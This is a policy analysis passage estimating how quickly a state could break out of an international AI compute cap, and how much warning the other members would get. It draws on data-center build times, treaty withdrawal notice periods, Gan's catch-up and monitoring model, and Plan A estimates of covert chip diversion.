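A state could also start with a building that lacks only its chips. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes one in Afton, Texas, where the cloud company CoreWeave had a roof, cooling and generators in place in June 2026 but probably still had to install chips. At xAI's pace, a state with such a building could start training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Getting all its chips to run together would take three to four months, allowing three months to fill the building, as Oracle needed in Abilene, and another month to join the halls.

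Building a cluster on open land would take an estimated 15 to 30 months. Envision reportedly finished 120 MW of buildings and power supply in China in just under a year, and adding three months to fill them with chips gives the lower figure. The upper figure is the median for the five American campuses built on open land that have chips running. Abilene's first building took 18 months from the design meeting to full operation, near the fast end of the range.

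The assumption about power could be the furthest off. The 100 MW example took 60 months with a new building and an ordinary grid connection. The United States could probably avoid that wait. Epoch AI calculated that a national project could expand the campus at Abilene to 7.4 gigawatts using only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, or one at Homer City using about 6% of Pennsylvania's. A country with a weak grid could not requisition that much power as easily.

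A higher cap would not necessarily lengthen these builds in proportion. Because newer chips pack more computing into each rack, xAI installed 278,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 within eight months of first clearing the land. With H100s, it needed almost ten months to reach 200,000. A cluster of 278,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁷ operations after 104 days of training.

### How much of that time is warning

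If other states notice a breakout on the day it begins, they have until the end of training to respond. For a 10²⁶ cap and a 90-day run on 32,000 chips, that is 8–16 months if the cluster goes into an existing building and 18–33 months if it is built on open land, minus any time when assembly and training overlap.

Governments may notice much later. At Colossus 2, nearly all the chillers for the first cluster were outdoors about eight weeks before the cluster came online. A government that recognized a similar site at that stage would have about five months before training finished, counting those eight weeks and the 90 days of training.

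A breakout at a running data center may involve no visible construction. A site the size of Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁶ operations after about ten days of training, so the window would be between two and a half weeks and two and a half months even if others learned of the decision immediately. Training time shrinks as sites grow. Epoch AI reported that the leading data centers had 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and projected 5 million for Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater when complete. A site with 5 million would pass 10²⁷ operations in six days.

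### How much notice a treaty should require

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. This period is meant for the case where a state outside the agreement already has the chips and has started to build. The notice must not last longer than that state would need to overtake the members, so that they can resume training in time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

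Finke's recommendation rests on two build times, four months and twelve months, for clusters of very different sizes. xAI brought 100,000 H100s online in about four months. The first gigawatt at Colossus 2 had roughly eight times that computing power and took 13 to 15.5 months, longer than the twelve months Finke cites from the plans. The longer build time fits a breakout better, because Finke sets the limit at about what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run. An outside state with little experience of such projects would probably need even more time.

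Finke also leaves out the training run. Even if the outside state matched xAI's 131 days in Memphis, a 90-day run would bring its total to more than seven months. After four months' notice, members would have about three months left to detect the project, decide what to do and train a model of their own. Four months is therefore a cautious choice for this case, provided the members notice early. If they recognized the site only eight weeks before it was finished, as in the chiller example, they would have less than a month left.

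A member that wants to leave in order to break the limit could fit out a building during the notice period and start training as soon as the period ended. If it already had large data centers running, the notice might be nearly all the warning the other members got. A longer notice period is safer in that case.

Other treaties vary widely in how much notice they require before a member withdraws. Finke lists three months for the Biological Weapons Convention and for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The original START treaty required six months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites. A treaty could also set a short notice period for withdrawal over a proven outside threat and a long one for withdrawal for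 any other reason.

### A response window that shrinks

Gan's model measures warning differently, as the time a cheating country needs to catch up with a rival that has paused. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. While the leader stands still, diffusion slows as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant research speed, Gan gives the catch-up time as:

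catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

In the full model, computing capacity doubles every six months, even during the pause, and research output doubles every year. As a result, a follower that cheats one year into the pause catches up in 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs only 5.74, compared with 12 if it cheats immediately. The visible gap is the same in all three cases.

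Whether the pause survives depends on the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. Cheating is no better than cooperating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

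More monitoring raises the chance of detecting cheating, and so does a longer window in which to find it. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that much monitoring produces an average of 0.056 findings a month. This gives a 32% chance of detection over 6.89 months, the shortest window that can sustain the agreement. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower can catch up in less time than that, so the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement.

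Small changes in the inputs move that date a long way:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
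| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |

The window shrinks whenever capacity grows while the gap stays fixed, so that result is much more reliable than the figure of 6.89 months. A treaty should not adopt that figure as a standard. It rests on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, and the model treats being overtaken at the paused level as a decisive loss. In the same calibration, the leader could wait out the full three-year pause, restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. Deterrence also does not guarantee safety, since a 32% chance of detection leaves a country that cheats anyway with a 68% chance of success.

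In Gan's model, the follower has its computing installed from the start. If it instead needed five months to assemble a cluster in an existing building, and began two years into the pause, it would reach the leader's level after about 9.8 months, five for assembly and 4.8 for catching up. That is well above the critical window, so the agreement could still hold. This extension of the model only works if inspectors are as likely to find the construction as the research.

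Most of the countries Gan has in mind would already have a working data center if they cheated, because both sides keep their chips running during the pause for customers and for safety research. Assembly would therefore add at most two months to a breakout.

### Breakout estimates in Plan A

The AI Futures Project has estimated the size and chance of success of a secret project under Plan A. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the plan's research team, quotes this estimate, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the comment was written, before allowing for later detection. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the median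 share at roughly 0.5%.

A project of that size could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 19 days if its chips could work together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and to gain a decisive advantage over countries with far more computing power. Passing a numerical cap is much easier, so the decade should not serve as an estimate of breakout time under a treaty like the draft.

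The state would also have to spread the chips across 150 sites to keep each one below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size above which satellites can reliably find them. Linking that many sites for one run would be far harder than linking the 20 that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers. The year of diversion before the deal is all preparation, and most of the assembly would still remain after it.

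The AI Futures Project's estimates of a covert project's chance of success depend on what counts as success. A comment on its blog quotes the authors as giving a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough in their scenario. They conclude that a country would not find it worth trying. The commenter objects that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from the deal even if its secret project failed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%.

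The same post gives a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Forethought calculates how fast development could then go from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing grew a hundredfold by 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. After another hundredfold increase by 2040, it would take less than a day.

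On those numbers, a violation that takes several days to detect could be over before anyone responds. Plan A's main safeguard is to make each country's chips depend on regular encrypted permission from the other country, and to put each country's data centers where the other could easily destroy them. Forethought doubts that leaders would act quickly enough, because destroying a rival's data centers would mean losing their own, and a few days of deliberation could be too long.
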